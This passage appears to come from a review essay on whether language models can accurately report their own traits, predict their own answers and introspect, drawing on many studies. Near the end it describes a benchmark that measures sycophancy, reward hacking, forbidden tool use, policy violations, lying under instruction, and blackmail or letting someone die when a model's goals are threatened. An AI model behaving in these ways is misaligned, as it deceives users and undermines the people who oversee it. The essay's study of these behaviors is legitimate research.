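The hypothesis does better if it allows for developers disagreeing about caution. One may train its models to present themselves as careful, while another trains them to present themselves as willing to engage. All three Anthropic models in the study described themselves as less guarded than the average model, which is compatible with this. If self-descriptions follow each company's preferences more closely than they follow behavior, they will rank models from different companies incorrectly. Testing this would require knowing what each developer rewarded, and developers rarely publish that in enough detail.

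One possible explanation that involves neither property is that the scale and the raters measured slightly different things. Only six of the 16 guardedness items are about refusing or treating requests as risky. Most of the others describe a dry, impersonal style, such as preferring standard sources or keeping one's own perspective out of an answer. The raters instead judged whether the AI held back from fully engaging with the request. A model could honestly report an impersonal style and still answer every request in full.

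Another is a habit of agreeing with whatever statement the model sees. Agreeing with any item raises the score on the guardedness, boldness and verbosity scales and lowers it on the responsiveness and deference scales, so a model with this habit will look guarded, bold and wordy, but neither responsive nor deferential. The correlations between the five self-report scores fit this to some extent. Three of the ten are large (−.63 between responsiveness and boldness, −.64 between deference and guardedness, .43 between responsiveness and deference), and all three have the sign that the habit would produce. The other seven are weak, so the habit can't be the whole explanation. But the same models also showed it on a standard Big Five questionnaire, where they scored about 0.6 points higher on items that describe an extravert than on items that describe an introvert.

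The choice of prompts may also matter, because guardedness can show only when a request gives some reason for caution, and most of the 20 prompts do not. On the four prompts that Contreras chose for this trait, which include the fake license and a question about treating depression with magic mushrooms, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was .35. That estimate deserves little weight, because it rests on six to nine ratings per model and its interval includes zero. An earlier version of the analysis also had a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected an error in how the items were scored. Still, the result leaves open the possibility that models can report their guardedness with some accuracy, and that most of the prompts can't show it.

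Deference illustrates how a shift in the overall level of models' self-ratings might disrupt their ranking. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 5, so each rejected a deferential description of itself. The differences between models were small but stable, since scores from the first 15 runs correlated .965 with scores from the last 15. However, how firmly a model rejected the description had no detectable relation to how deferential people found it.

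### When language models grade the answers

Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings, the highest figure for any trait, but only .18 with human ratings. A developer who compared the questionnaire with LLM judges alone to save money would have concluded that it measures responsiveness well.

Some gap between the two figures could arise simply because human ratings are noisier. Contreras therefore asked how low the human figure could fall if all three measures reflected the same underlying quality. Let a, b and c be the correlations of that quality with self-report, judge ratings and human ratings, none of them negative. Then

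self-report and judges = ab, judges and humans = bc, self-report and humans = ac

The product of the first two correlations is ab²c, which is at most ac because b² is at most 1. So the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is .18, which suggests that the self-reports share something with the LLM judges that they don't share with the human raters.

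The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gives p = .04, but that is a single test and would not remain significant after correcting for five traits. Contreras also checked whether the judges were responding to surface features that models mention when describing themselves. The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The models and judges may share a learned idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Checking that several LLM judges agree would not reveal this or any other shared influence, because all of the judges could have it.

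### Characters that can read their own description

If missing information is the main obstacle, models should report a trait well when they are given a description of it. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) gave each of 100 GPT-4o agents a name, an age and adjectives specifying its level of each Big Five trait. Each agent then talked through five scenarios with each of 15 observer agents, which played its friends, relatives and colleagues. Afterwards, the agent and its observers each filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire about the agent.

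The agents' self-reports correlated between .93 and .97 with the assigned levels, so they reliably repeated what their prompt said, but whether the reports were accurate depends on how the agents behaved. In a small set of human ratings of the same dialogues, self-reports correlated with people's impressions strongly for extraversion (.79), fairly well for agreeableness (.63), weakly for neuroticism (.22) and negatively for openness (−.25). The observer agents' combined ratings matched people's impressions better than self-reports did for openness (.48), agreeableness (.85) and neuroticism (.42), and about as well for extraversion.

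This is roughly what observability would predict. A vivid imagination, for example, may not come up when two cousins plan a dinner. Agreement between self-reports and observer agents fit the prediction less well. It was highest for conscientiousness, at about .90, and lowest for openness, at about .65, but it reached .85 for neuroticism, which is supposed to be hard to observe. An agent instructed to be anxious probably puts the anxiety into words because it has no other way to express it.

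Agents reported their agreeableness accurately relative to one another, but not its absolute level. Their self-reports correlated with observers' ratings at about .85, yet observers rated them 0.91 points more agreeable on the five-point scale than they rated themselves. The difference is about one standard deviation (d = 1.07), compared with only 0.26 in studies of people, and is the opposite of what self-flattery would produce. Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training biases the self-reports. Given how closely the self-reports followed the prompt, it seems at least as likely that training softened the behavior, so that an agent told to be rude reports that it is rude but stays fairly polite. However, the observers were also GPT-4o agents and may have been generous in their ratings.

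An assistant without an assigned personality has no such description to repeat, so the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary self-reports. It does show that a model can describe its instructions almost perfectly but its behavior much less accurately.

### Favorable answers on personality questionnaires

The first direct evidence on evaluativeness came from questionnaires that did not measure behavior. Social desirability bias is the tendency to answer survey questions in ways that make one look good. *LLMs Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in models that took Big Five questionnaires. According to Contreras's summary, a model's answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait as it saw more items, apparently because the items made it clearer that this was an evaluation. GPT-4's answers changed by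 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. The effect remained when the items were paraphrased or reordered. Reversing the wording of every item reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, so a habit of agreeing can't explain all of it.

These models are now several generations old, but the finding is still useful because it shows, without measuring behavior, that some self-reports are inaccurate. A model's general tendencies do not depend on how much of a questionnaire it has seen. If its answers shift by more than a standard deviation when that amount changes, at least one set of answers must misstate the level of the tendency.

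Newer models still describe themselves favorably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* compares the average of 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire with published human averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 scored 4.69 on conscientiousness, where people average 3.55, and 2.11 on neuroticism, where people average 3.04. These differences are about 1.6 and 1.1 human standard deviations. On extraversion, the most neutral of the five traits in Vazire's scheme, GPT-5 scored 3.10 and people 3.18. We would expect this pattern if evaluativeness biased the answers, but also if the answers were true, since an assistant that never gets tired may well be more conscientious than the average person. Showing bias would require a separate measure of the model's traits to compare its answers with.

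Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, supplied a comparison by giving models a known personality. They had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented people whose Big Five levels they had chosen in advance. Each character filled in the questionnaire twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. The measure of distortion was

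d = average shift between the two conditions / standard deviation of the shifts

When the models rated their agreement with each statement, their answers shifted in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, and every shift was statistically significant. Okada and colleagues then presented the same 60 statements in 30 pairs and had the models choose which statement in each pair fitted better. The paired statements described different traits but were almost equally desirable, so there was little to gain by faking, and only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

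The formula gives a large value when all the characters shift by a similar amount, so a large d mostly indicates a change in the characters' overall level rather than their order. Under honest instructions, the agreement ratings often recovered the assigned personalities slightly better than the pairs did, perhaps because the ratings gave 60 answers and the pairs gave 30. For most models, the scores from the pairs still correlated at least .50 with the assigned levels. Pairing therefore removes most of the instructed distortion but moderately reduces accuracy.

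Okada and colleagues told the models to fake their answers, and tested whether they could report a personality written in the prompt. An assistant asked about its own caution has no such text to consult, however good the questions are, so these results don't show that pairing makes a model's ordinary self-description accurate.

### Denials of bias

Prejudice is one of the most evaluative traits, and people are well known to disavow prejudices that show in their behavior. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same gap in eight models trained to avoid biased answers. Such models do well on tests that ask about stereotypes openly. In this study, they instead paired words with social groups, in an adaptation of psychology's implicit association test, and made relative decisions between people from different groups.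 Their responses showed stereotyped patterns across race, gender, religion and health.

The openly egalitarian answer understates the model's level of bias if it is read as a claim that the model's associations and choices are unbiased. Evaluativeness is probably part of the reason, because developers train specifically against biased statements. Low observability also contributes, because one decision about one job applicant rarely reveals a bias. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions that differ in little except the applicant's group. A model that never sees such a comparison has no more evidence of the pattern than a user does. Since every model trained in this way gives much the same denial, nobody could use the denials to rank models by how biased they are, even if the denials were sincere in some sense.

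### Self-ratings compared with advice

The best comparison for traits less visible than verbosity and less charged than prejudice is by Taubenfeld and colleagues at Google, who studied empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in 25 models. They adapted statements from human questionnaires for models. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another's shoes when upset became one about recommending that people do so. They then based several dilemmas (which psychologists call situational judgment tests) on each of the 155 adapted statements, so that the questionnaire and the dilemmas covered the same behavior.

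Taubenfeld and colleagues had three people check every dilemma and kept it only if all three agreed that it tested its statement. To see whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers mixed up the statements and dilemmas for 100 items, and the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 percent. A mismatch between self-report and advice is therefore unlikely to come from dilemmas unrelated to their statements.

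Taubenfeld and colleagues also addressed an objection that applies to most studies of this kind. A model might truthfully report that it favors seeing the other side and still advise against it when the other side is plainly wrong. So their main comparison uses only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of human annotators agreed, where neither action is obviously right. Self-reports predicted advice poorly on these dilemmas, and even more poorly across the full set.

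The models' self-ratings for impulsiveness looked too low for the advice they gave, as one would expect if training favors a prudent self-description. But a shift common to all 25 models could not explain why the self-ratings also often failed to rank the models correctly.

The same failure appeared within individual models. Taubenfeld and colleagues found no dependable relationship between how strongly a model agreed with a statement and how consistently its advice followed that statement. For several traits the relationship was slightly negative, which they interpret as no relationship rather than a stable reversal. They give no correlation coefficients or noise ceilings for this comparison, and the noise is probably considerable. A model tends to give the same recommendation in nearly all of its 20 responses to a dilemma, so each dilemma provides little more than one yes-or-no observation.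 With about 15 dilemmas per statement and a rate near 50 percent, chance alone produces an error with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. That could hide some real knowledge of which statements the model follows more consistently.

A more serious doubt comes from the instruction to recommend exactly one of the two actions in each dilemma, in no more than two sentences. This rule was added because without it most of the models answered that both actions were reasonable. In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking at once, whereas all the human annotators preferred to wait. That advice is impulsive, but a model that normally lays out both options and leaves the choice to the user is fairly cautious in ordinary use. Its self-rating may describe that habit better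 than its behavior when hedging is forbidden. In their summary for Google Research, Taubenfeld and colleagues mention only potential limitations in direct self-reporting and leave the wider dispute about its validity open, which is more defensible than the paper's own claim of rigorous evidence that self-reports lack predictive power.

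## Whether a model can predict its own answers better than an outsider can

Questionnaires elicit general self-descriptions, and a model that describes itself inaccurately might still correctly predict what it would do in a particular case. Researchers can test this by having the model predict its response to a prompt, then running it on that prompt and comparing the two.

Whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't matters even to a developer who only wants accurate predictions. If another model can predict the behavior equally well from past transcripts, asking the model itself adds nothing, and its answer may be biased by how training taught it to describe itself. If the model does know something extra, its predictions might still be accurate in situations for which nobody has transcripts.

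### What privileged access requires

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. People feel their own hunger, while everyone else has to infer it from what they say and do. For a language model, the definition needs an explicit comparison. Call a collection of prompts and the model's responses to them the record. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if

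accuracy of the model's own report > accuracy of the best outsider's prediction

where the outsider has the same record and uses no more computation. The limit on computation comes from Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, who count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do at the same cost or less. Without some such limit no model could qualify, because an outsider with a copy of the weights could reproduce everything the model does.

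*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a looser definition of introspection, which requires only that the report is accurate and that the internal state helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this would include a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody else has used on them, and says they have a fever, even though anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

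Song, Lederman and colleagues tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They repeated an experiment in which Comsa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. The four models they tested nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either. This is a harsh test, since temperature acts on the network's output after the network has finished computing it, so there may be nothing inside to detect. But the results show how easily a model can appear to introspect by reading its own text.

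The argument for privileged access has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model predicts its own behavior well.
2. An outsider trained on the same record predicts that behavior less well.
3. No other difference between the two predictors explains the gap.
4. Therefore the model uses something that the record does not contain.

Most of the dispute is about whether some other difference explains the gap, but in several important cases there is no gap to explain.

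### The founding experiment

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialized examples. A typical question gives a prompt and asks what the second character of the model's output would be. The correct answer is the character the model produced when it was actually given that prompt. Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first one, then compared how well the two predicted the first model's behavior on new prompts.

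| Behavior to predict | The model itself | Another model trained on its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions influence Llama 70B's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted properties of their own answers better than the other model did. If GPT-4o had done so only because it was the more capable predictor, it should also have predicted Llama 70B's answers better than Llama 70B did. Accuracies just under 50 percent are better than they sound, because a question about the second character of a response has many possible answers. For some properties, though, the models did no better than always guessing the most common behavior.

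Binder and colleagues then took a model that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again to change its behavior, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. A model that had merely memorized facts about its earlier answers should have kept predicting the old ones.

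The advantage disappeared for longer outputs, such as a movie review, and the training did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge. There was also no advantage for sycophancy. Llama 70B predicted whether a hint or a follow-up question would influence its answer much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior at least as well. Of all the behaviors in the experiment, sycophancy is the closest to what a user wants to know when asking whether an assistant gives in to pushback.

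### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulation. While processing the hypothetical question, it works out what it would answer and then identifies the second character of that answer. This would explain why the advantage is confined to short responses, because the network can't compose a whole movie review internally before it writes the first word. It would also explain why the model's predictions changed along with its behavior, since a changed network will simulate its new responses.

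Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a result that fits this account. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, so that its responses to certain prompts had arbitrarily assigned first or second words. The model could then say what its first or second word would be, although its training had included no such questions. A question about how the model would respond to a prompt contains that prompt, so the model can answer using whatever it has learned to associate with the prompt.

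Self-simulation counts as privileged access in the sense that it lets a model predict its own answers better than an outsider who has only a record of its behavior. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that it is not introspection in a stronger sense, because the model need not represent anything about its own states. It only has to produce an answer as it normally would and report a detail of it.

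Self-simulation is also of limited practical use. Asking a model for the second character of a one-word answer takes about as much effort as asking for the answer and looking at its second character. Under the strict definition, an outsider who is free to run the model would match it with no extra effort. Self-prediction would save real effort on a task with dozens of steps or a behavior spread over thousands of conversations, but a model is unlikely to be able to simulate itself in those cases.

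### Outsiders that are more like the model

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. Even after training on a sample of Llama's answers, GPT-4o may fall back on its own habits where the sample gives little guidance. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that such differences could produce the gap Binder and colleagues found even if Llama doesn't introspect. A fairer test would use an outsider that closely resembles the model it predicts.

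Their own experiment used 21 open models, including pairs that differ only in the random starting point of their training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they calculated which sentence each model gave a higher probability, without asking the model anything. Then they asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should agree more closely with its own probabilities than with those of a very similar model.

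Even within one model, answers and probabilities correlated at no more than about .25. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they were no better at predicting its own probabilities once the analysis took similarity into account. There was also no self-prediction advantage when the models chose between two possible next words, including in strings of random words where neither choice was correct.

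This is good evidence that an advantage over a dissimilar outsider proves little, but weaker evidence that models lack privileged access altogether. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not fine-tune their models, and Binder and colleagues had found that models needed fine-tuning to show strong signs of introspection. Comparing a model with a nearly identical one is also a very demanding test, because if two networks assign almost the same probabilities, a report that fits one will fit the other, however the model arrived at it.

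The strongest positive evidence since Binder and colleagues also shows that similarity matters. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to take a pattern of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B and say what kind of text produces it. They scored each description by using it to predict when the pattern would be active, then correlating these predictions with the real activity. On patterns taken from ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B scored about .50 for its own activity, compared with .21 for Qwen3-8B and .13 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

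But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, reached .49. The advantage therefore comes more from similarity between networks than from a model examining itself. The larger model also did poorly partly because different networks encode information in different formats. After Li and colleagues trained a component to convert between the two formats, the larger model's score rose from .13 to .34. Some gap remained, so a network does seem easier to explain for a model that uses the same format. Self-explanation could therefore be very useful to researchers studying a network's internals, even though a closely related model would work equally well.

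In other tests, an outsider who sees only the input can predict as well as the model. Earlier researchers had found that models could learn to predict labels computed from their own internal activity, and took this as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input matched the models. When they changed the labels so that they could no longer be inferred from the input's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

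### Nine kinds of question about behavior

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, measured whether a model answers questions about itself correctly, leaving aside how it knows. Their benchmark has nine tasks. In four of them, the model predicts whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, how likely that is, which of three edits would be most likely to change it, and which part of the prompt matters most. In three others, it has to write an edit that would change its answer, predict its full output, and say how often a given feature would appear in that output. In the last two, it gives its chance of answering a question correctly and the confidence it had in an earlier answer.

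Raw accuracy can mislead on such tasks. If edits change a model's answer only 5 percent of the time, a model that always says "no change" will be right 95 percent of the time without knowing anything about particular cases. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate

skill = the model's score − the score of a dummy predictor

where the dummy knows only the overall distribution of the model's behavior, such as its most common outcome or its average rate. Zero means that the self-reports contain no useful information about particular examples. Current models have some skill, but far less than the maximum, and more capable models are not consistently better. At predicting whether an edit would change their answers, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the strongest ones.

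In one example, Zeng and colleagues inserted a short misleading statement into a school arithmetic problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. Both models saw the edit and predicted that it would not change their answer. Accepting a false statement in the prompt is similar to deferring to a mistaken user, so models may also be wrong when they say that they can't be misled.

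In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate the probability that its code for a small programming problem would call any of a list of common built-in functions. It answered 0.92, reasoning that most solutions would use one of them, `max`, because that is the idiomatic choice. Only one of five samples called any of the listed functions, a rate of 0.20. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. But if it were 92 percent, a result this low would occur only about once in 5,000 sets of five samples. The model's reasoning relied on what programmers usually do and used nothing specific to Opus 4.7. Zeng and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate failures, so the examples do not indicate how common such errors are.

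Training helps models predict their own answers. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions, which raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on material kept out of the training data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports large improvements from training models to predict how edits would affect them. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can change the behavior itself, so an accurate description of the old model may not fit the new one. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by periodically updating the correct answers during training, which made no significant difference.

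These gains don't establish privileged access, because they are measured against a model's own earlier performance, not against an outsider that has learned the same kind of task. Zeng and colleagues asked trained models to predict how likely edits were to change each other's answers, and Qwen could outperform Llama at predicting Llama. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage in predicting themselves on this task, so the result is mixed, but in general a predictor's ability seems to matter at least as much as whose behavior it is predicting. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) similarly found that models were at most marginally more accurate at predicting which considerations their own forecasts would depend on than which considerations another model's would.

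### One response, a long response and a disposition

Naphade and colleagues distinguish several things a model might know about its own policy, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible next words after any given text. Short-term introspection concerns the next few words, as when a model predicts the fifth word of its answer. Long-term introspection concerns what emerges over a long output, such as which side of an ethical dilemma the model will take after reasoning at length. Inverse introspection is identifying the prompt that produced a given output. They use "mechanistic introspection" for knowledge of the network's parameters and internal activity.

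Policy introspection means computing f(π, s), where π is the policy and s is the text so far. Even long-term introspection starts from one particular s, so it is not the same as knowing a disposition, which is a rate across many texts.

Naphade and colleagues tested ten models without fine-tuning, on tasks covering all three kinds of policy introspection. On the whole, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021), which suggests that self-prediction does not depend entirely on fine-tuning. But the predicting models had no record of the target's behavior to learn from, so the comparison does not meet the definition. A model that assumed every assistant would answer as it does would also predict itself well and other models badly.

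To test long-term introspection in GPT-5.2, they compared three probability distributions over the two options in each dilemma: the model's choice after step-by-step reasoning, its immediate choice, and its prediction, made without reasoning, of what it would choose after reasoning. The prediction was much closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate choice was. They conclude that models have latent access to their long-term behavior.

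A prompt that merely makes the model less certain could produce the same kind of improvement, because the measure of closeness, Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a model chooses one option 70 percent of the time after reasoning and 99 percent of the time when it answers immediately. The divergence between those two distributions is about 0.78. A prediction of 50 percent, which contains no information about the dilemma, has a divergence of only about 0.08 from the distribution after reasoning. Comparing the model's predictions with a constant answer of 50 percent would help show whether the improvement comes from more than reduced certainty.

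### Confidence in one's own answers

Researchers have studied self-prediction longest in the form of confidence, the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. Confidence clearly shows the difference between order and level. The level is right if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. Researchers often measure order with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

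Models usually misjudge how likely they are to succeed, but they can partly tell which tasks they are more likely to succeed at. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 popular models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that all the models they tested overestimated their chances of completing tasks, but most could distinguish the tasks they were more likely to complete better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

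The newest evidence shows the same pattern on problems near the limit of what models can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The probabilities were far too high, but they separated the problems it settled from those it didn't better than chance would (AUROC 0.714). Because the model had already left out problems it considered unlikely, the AUROC may understate how well it can rank problems in general. The effort was exploratory and had no fixed budget for each problem, so the outcomes do not give exact success rates against which to judge the probabilities.

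A model's overconfidence depends partly on whether an answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. They gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when the user rather than the assistant was shown giving them, but up to 60 percent when it was the assistant. Difficulty can't explain the difference, since the answers were the same.

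Even when a model's confidence is informative, it mostly doesn't reflect special access to whether its answers are right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned models to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions about itself were right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama3-70B. A much smaller model, trained on the past successes and failures of eight models, predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B's own untrained confidence did. Past performance therefore seems to be more useful than self-examination. This fits Barkan and colleagues' finding that some models became less overconfident once their earlier failures were included in the conversation.

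Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 80 percent agreement on factual questions and 75 percent on mathematics, so an outsider can predict another model fairly well by treating it as a copy of itself. They trained classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own internal activity or from another model's, then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activity now gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions, but none on mathematics.

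This may be because models differ in which facts they have stored, while a hard calculation is hard for most models. Privileged access may therefore require information that is specific to the model and present while it processes the question. Classifiers extracted this information from outside the model, which does not show that the model can put it into words.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models can act on such information, rather than asking them to describe it. In one game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose ability it had observed. Its choices correlated modestly with its own uncertainty after Ackerman controlled for how difficult the question looked (partial correlations of at most about .3 to .5). In the other game, Ackerman told the model that its previous answer, which it could not see, was wrong,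 and asked for a different one. To do this well, the model must work out what it would have said. Only three models, all from OpenAI, succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies could not explain.

### Why noticing a present state does not reveal a rate

The clearest evidence that models have some access to their internal states comes from concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activity in another conversation while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time when the injection had a suitable strength and location. They reported the injection before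 the concept had affected their visible output, so neither the models nor an outsider could have inferred it from the text.

Later work confirms that models can detect injected concepts, but suggests that this shows less about introspection than it first appeared to. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates in open models and no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected an injection 54 percent of the time at the most favorable location, but it named the right concept no more than 14 percent of the time at any location. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The model seems to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Singh and colleagues found that four open models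 often also reported an injection when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept.

Even when a model has access to a state, its rating of that state can be poor. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models of up to 27 billion parameters rate qualities such as how happy or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with measurements of internal activity. Asking the question changed the state being rated. Among cases with a significant positive relationship, activity before the question explained 2 percent of the variation in ratings, and activity after it explained about 14 percent.

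Training may give models better access to their internal states. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, taught models to report internal facts such as which of their specialized subnetworks had been most active on a given word. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning on such tasks can teach a model to produce the right answer without relying on the internal state it is reporting, and proposes a training method to correct this.

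If somebody asked a model in a new conversation how often it gives in to users, it would have no impulse to give in at that moment, so there would be nothing to detect even if it could detect every such impulse as it arose. Unless training had stored a summary of how often it gives in, the model would have to imagine many situations, predict its response to each and average the predictions.

That average can be wrong even when most of the predictions are right. Suppose a model predicts correctly 75 percent of the time whether it will give in, close to Llama 70B's accuracy on sycophancy, and is equally accurate when it will give in and when it won't. If it gives in on a share p of the prompts, it will predict

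0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A true rate of 10 percent becomes a predicted rate of 30 percent, while a true rate of 50 percent stays at 50. The situations stay in the same order, but the differences between their rates shrink by half and the low rates look much too high. If accuracy also varies between kinds of situation, the order can change. A developer who had measured the real rate in a few situations could correct for a constant error of this kind, but the same correction would work on predictions from GPT-4o, which were at least as accurate.

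## Whether reports about general tendencies are about the model that gives them

Even without a record of its past conversations, a model can use what it knows about AI assistants to estimate how often it gives in to users, just as someone can guess how late a teenager they have never met sleeps on Saturdays. The estimate may be useful, but any other model could have given it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar) tests whether models' answers about their own tendencies are specific to themselves. Models predicted their own rates of behavior and answered the same question about AI agents in general, and both answers were compared with measured behavior. The models' answers about themselves were no more accurate in ranking situations by how often the behavior occurred, but they were more flattering.

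### How the test works

The study uses nine behavioral evaluations, each divided into conditions such as exam subjects or types of scenario. The researchers measured how often each model showed the behavior in each condition, and a prediction method has to estimate these rates.

| Evaluation | Behavior to predict | Conditions in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct exam answer when the user objects | 23 |
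| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Favoring some demographic groups over others in decisions about loans, jobs, parole and so on | 33 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 |
| Airline policy | Making a booking change that the airline's rules forbid | 7 |
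| Airline hand-offs | Passing the customer on to a human employee | 7 |
| MASK | Asserting something it does not believe when its instructions push it to | 9 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting someone die when its goals are threatened | 24 |

The twelve model entries come from six companies. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

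Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen prediction methods. Depending on the method, the model may be given only a short description of the situation, its own measured rates in other conditions, or the exact test items. The question may be about "you" or about "capable AI agents in general" (the generic-agent question), and the answer may be a percentage or a choice between two situations. A few methods don't query the model. One of these, the cross-model mean, predicts a model's rate in each condition from the average measured rate of the other models.

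They set aside some conditions as a frozen test split and scored it only once, to avoid choosing methods that happened to fit the results. They chose each method's settings on the remaining conditions and wrote down thirteen predictions before scoring the test split. Nine predictions held, one held partly and three failed.

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations. The average excludes 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In nine of these, the model never showed the behavior, so the conditions had no order to predict. In the other six, the noise ceiling was too low.

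Llama-3.3-70B's results on sycophancy illustrate the procedure. Its self-report was 0 for every subject, and in the example Blandfort and Pawar give, it also answered 0 when asked about a capable AI assistant. They then showed it the exact questions and the user's objections, one at a time, and averaged its predictions within each subject. These averages correlated .20 with its measured rates. The cross-model mean, which doesn't require asking Llama anything, correlated .37 with those rates. One model's results prove little, since chance typically moves a correlation by about .13 even with all 57 exam subjects, but the averages over all models and evaluations show the same pattern.

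### Answers about the model and answers about AI in general

| Information used | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself (self-report) | .04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | .19 |
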